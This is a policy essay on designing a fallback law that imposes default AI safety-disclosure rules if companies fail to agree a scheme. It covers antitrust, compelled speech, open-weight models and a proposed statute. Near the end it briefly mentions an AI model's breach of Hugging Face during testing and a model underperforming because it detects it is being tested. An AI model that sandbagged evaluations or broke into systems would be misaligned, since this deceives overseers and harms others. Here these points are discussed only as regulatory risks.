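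A list of tests for AI models goes out of date much faster than a poster about broccoli. According to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour in the year to February 2026. If a legislature had written a fallback at the start of that year with tests based on ten-minute tasks, the best models would all have passed by the time it applied, and the results wouldn't have shown how much more they could do.

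Some duties go out of date much more slowly. Whatever its next model can do, a company can still publish its safety framework, report a break-in and keep its raw test results. A legislature could put these duties in the statute and leave the list of dangers and tests to an annex that the authority updates. The old list would stay in force until a new one replaced it, so a delay by the authority wouldn't leave a gap.

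The threshold for deciding which models to cover will also become outdated. Several laws base it on the computing power used in training. But Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a model below the threshold could be more dangerous than one above it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend having a way to replace the measure as well as the number. Business Standard reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. A definition written to change the terminology in government documents may not be precise enough to determine whether a company has a legal duty.

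### Refusers, foreign developers and open-weight models

A law can bind a company that refuses to join a scheme if the company has business it could lose in the country. Meta, for example, has large businesses in both the United States and Europe. A foreign developer that sells access to its model also has customers and payments that an authority could cut off.

A fallback law is harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download, copy and modify the weights. A developer can still write a framework and test the model before release, but it may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer. Nobody can recall the copies if the fallback takes effect after release, so the duty to disclose has to apply before the weights are published.

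A foreign developer with no local business could ignore even that. The authority could then put duties on the sites that distribute the model, as Australia has done, or on cloud companies that run it for customers. Large platforms would probably comply, but people could still get the weights elsewhere. The law would give the public some information about most widely used models, but very little about models from foreign developers determined to avoid it.

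### Antitrust law when rivals agree

Companies in a small industry can more easily agree on disclosure, but also on things that harm customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

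The risk under competition law depends on what the companies agree to. A common form for reporting incidents should raise few concerns, because it leaves every company free to set its own prices and release dates. An agreement to delay new models, or to refuse to deal with developers outside the scheme, would be much riskier.

Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private fire safety association with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The company argued that this was protected lobbying because many governments adopted the code as law, but the Court disagreed.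 A large AI company could misuse a safety standard in the same way, for example by insisting on tests that only the richest developers can afford.

In 1990, six years before the television ratings law, Congress gave the television industry a three-year antitrust exemption to develop joint guidelines on violence. The exemption did not cover boycotts. A fallback law for AI could similarly exempt only talks about disclosure, for a limited time and with an official present. Companies could also avoid most of the antitrust risk by submitting separate schemes or, as in the EU, by letting independent experts write a common one.

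### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2014 the full D.C. Circuit applied this lenient test to country-of-origin labels on meat.

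Courts have been stricter when a law makes companies express opinions on contested subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, found that requirements in two of the state's laws probably violated the First Amendment. One required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the assessments to the state on request. The second decision suggests that an AI company could challenge a required risk report under the First Amendment even if only the government would read it.

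xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, an AI disclosure law, arguing that it compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling helps legislators who want to require factual summaries, but it is less relevant to requirements to predict catastrophic harm.

The rules safest from legal challenge would therefore require companies to disclose facts: which tests they ran, what the results were and which incidents occurred. A requirement to declare how dangerous a model is would be easier to challenge. Lawyers for the state could argue that disclosing safety tests on a commercial product is much closer to labelling meat than to giving an opinion about hate speech, but developers would surely contest this.

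A voluntary scheme makes a lawsuit less likely, since companies seldom sue over promises they chose to make. But the risk that a court will strike down the fallback law as unconstitutional still weakens the pressure on companies to agree to a scheme. If they see a 40 percent chance of that happening, the largest burden they will accept to avoid the law falls by 40 percent.

### The case for the design

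The strongest argument for letting companies try to agree a scheme first is that they know their models best. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector will build the technical tools that regulators need. Bommasani and colleagues also see advantages in using industry's knowledge, as long as someone independently verifies companies' safety claims.

A fallback law also lets legislators commit to act now and leave some of the detail until later. This is a compromise between the two risks in what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. An automatic fallback lets legislators defer less of the detail, because they have to write default rules at the start.

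The political argument for a fallback law is that it could win votes from legislators who disagree about regulation. Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" when the companies signed the accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Legislators who share that view could support a fallback law because it lets companies try to agree a scheme first, while those who distrust companies could support it because rules will follow if they don't agree one. But the sponsors of the leading bills want duties from the start, so the compromise may attract fewer votes than it seems.

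For a document that most large developers had already written, a direct duty was at least as fast as a voluntary scheme. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the EU's experts wrote their code in less than a year. Supporters could still claim that voluntary schemes are faster by comparing that code with the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would take 18 months to start.

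### The case against it

The most obvious objection is delay. If a law gives companies a year to agree, they have no new duties during that year and may release several models. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring incident reports immediately and leaving harder subjects, such as what makes a capability test adequate, to negotiation.

A fallback law may also produce a weak scheme, since companies will rarely offer more than they need to avoid the state's rules. Stricter default rules would lead to a stronger scheme only if whoever judged it could recognise a weak one and was willing to reject it.

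The companies may also capture the process, so that it serves their interests more than the public's. Hadfield and Clark call excessive reliance on industry a "democratic deficit", because many questions about AI involve values as well as technical facts. One such question is how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept in return for faster medical research, and an engineer at an AI company has no special right to decide it. Clark works for Anthropic, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry.

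One answer is for the legislature to decide which dangers matter and what the public should learn, and for companies to propose methods of testing and reporting. This wouldn't eliminate capture, because a choice of method can hide a choice about how much risk to accept. For example, a company that proposes to test a model for only a day has in effect decided how much danger it is willing to miss. Outside experts would need enough access to challenge such choices.

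Shen and colleagues raise a broader doubt about disclosure. They describe an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the checks on its accuracy, and an "impact gap" between disclosure and any change in what developers do. A company could report every incident accurately and still cause more. The strongest reply is that a regulator, customer or court can use the reports to act against the company, but this requires someone with both the information and the power to act.

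### Other designs

A direct mandate imposes duties on companies without first asking them to agree on a scheme. It suits published frameworks and incident reports, because an authority knows what it wants companies to provide and can check whether they have provided it. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already work this way. A fallback law is more useful where officials don't yet know what a good disclosure would contain.

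Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can show they achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete and, Hadfield and Clark hope, invent better ways to monitor AI. For example, a regulator for banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions. Governments would audit the regulators, and one regulator could hold licences in several countries.

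Letting developers choose among private regulators could bring in expertise that governments lack. But a developer might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to detect leniency. For bank fraud, it could count fraudulent transactions, but catastrophes are too rare for that method. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another's have a 1 in 100 chance. The more dangerous group would still have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 99 percent for the safer group. A government that counted disasters would probably give both regulators the same score.

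Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't work in all circumstances. It may suit everyday uses of AI better than the most extreme risks of frontier models. Even for those risks, competing evaluators could help develop better tests if the government judged their methods instead of waiting for disasters.

Rules can also take effect when a model reaches a stated capability, whatever the date. For instance, stricter reporting could begin once a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Such a rule keeps pace with the technology and puts no burden on companies whose models never reach that level. But the company usually runs the test that would trigger the rule, so it has a reason not to test too thoroughly, as chemical companies did.

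A legislature could make stricter default rules apply on a fixed date or when a model reached a specified capability, whichever came first. After that date, a company could avoid the rules only by showing that its model lacked the capability, so it would gain nothing by not testing the model.

### A fallback for the White House accord

The accord already contains the beginnings of a disclosure scheme, including an external auditor. But it doesn't specify who picks the auditors, as NDTV Profit points out. Suppose Congress added a fallback by passing a law on 1 July 2027:

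| Part | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Every developer that offers a frontier model or publishes its weights in the United States, whether or not it signed the accord |
| Immediate duty | Report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours, including break-ins during testing |
| Dates | Schemes due by 1 October 2027, decisions by 1 December, default rules from 1 January 2028 |
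| Items in a scheme | A public safety framework; a confidential report on dangerous-capability tests, with raw records, before each release; a public summary of each audit |
| Judge | A technical office in the Commerce Department, which can demand more records and assign auditors |
| Default rules | The same items on a government form, tests by evaluators whom the office chooses, and a 30-day wait before release |
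| Updating | The office revises its list of dangers and tests every six months, and approval of a scheme lapses after a year |

The default rules would apply automatically to any developer without an approved scheme. Suppose four of the accord's signatories submit a joint scheme, one submits its own and one submits nothing. The office approves the joint scheme but rejects the individual one because it leaves out raw test records. From 1 January, the four companies follow their joint scheme and the other two follow the default rules.

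If the office decided nothing, all six would have to follow the default rules. The companies would therefore have a reason to want the office properly staffed, unlike those that benefited from weak enforcement in Germany. They would also have a reason to press the office for quick, lenient approvals.

The wait makes the default rules worse for companies than the scheme. According to an NDTV Profit headline, OpenAI's revenue is nearly $70 billion a year, or about $190 million a day. If waiting 30 days to release a new model cost the company even 1 percent of its revenue in that period, it would lose about $58 million, far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation. If the voluntary scheme cost $20 million per release, a company facing this loss would choose the scheme if it thought the wait had more than about a 34 percent chance of applying.

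The fallback could still fail, for example if a court suspended the wait. Developers could argue that publishing a model's weights is speech and that the government may not delay it. If the company in the example thought the wait had a 25 percent chance of surviving, its expected loss would be about $14 million, and joining the scheme would no longer be worth the $20 million cost. Congress could write the default rules so that each part stands separately, which would keep the reporting duties in force if a court blocked the wait.

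Congress could also postpone the date, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI systems, and companies could ask for a delay as late as December 2027. No statute can stop a later Congress from changing it, but the law could at least bar the office from granting extensions, so that any delay would need a public vote in Congress.

Developers could also exploit the definition of a release. They change their models constantly, and one might present a much more capable model as a minor update to avoid the report and the wait. The office would have to judge updates by what the model can do, so it would again face the problem of measuring capability.

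A model can also be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so a report due at release would have come too late. The law could instead require the report before a company gives a new model access to the internet or lets it work without close supervision. This would cover more of the risk, but the office would have to inspect work that companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

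The audits might be poor even if every company met every deadline. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the listed tests and kept the records, but miss that the model had underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. To catch this, the office would need to rerun some tests itself under more realistic conditions. That would require staff who could design tests the developers hadn't thought of, as well as access to the models.
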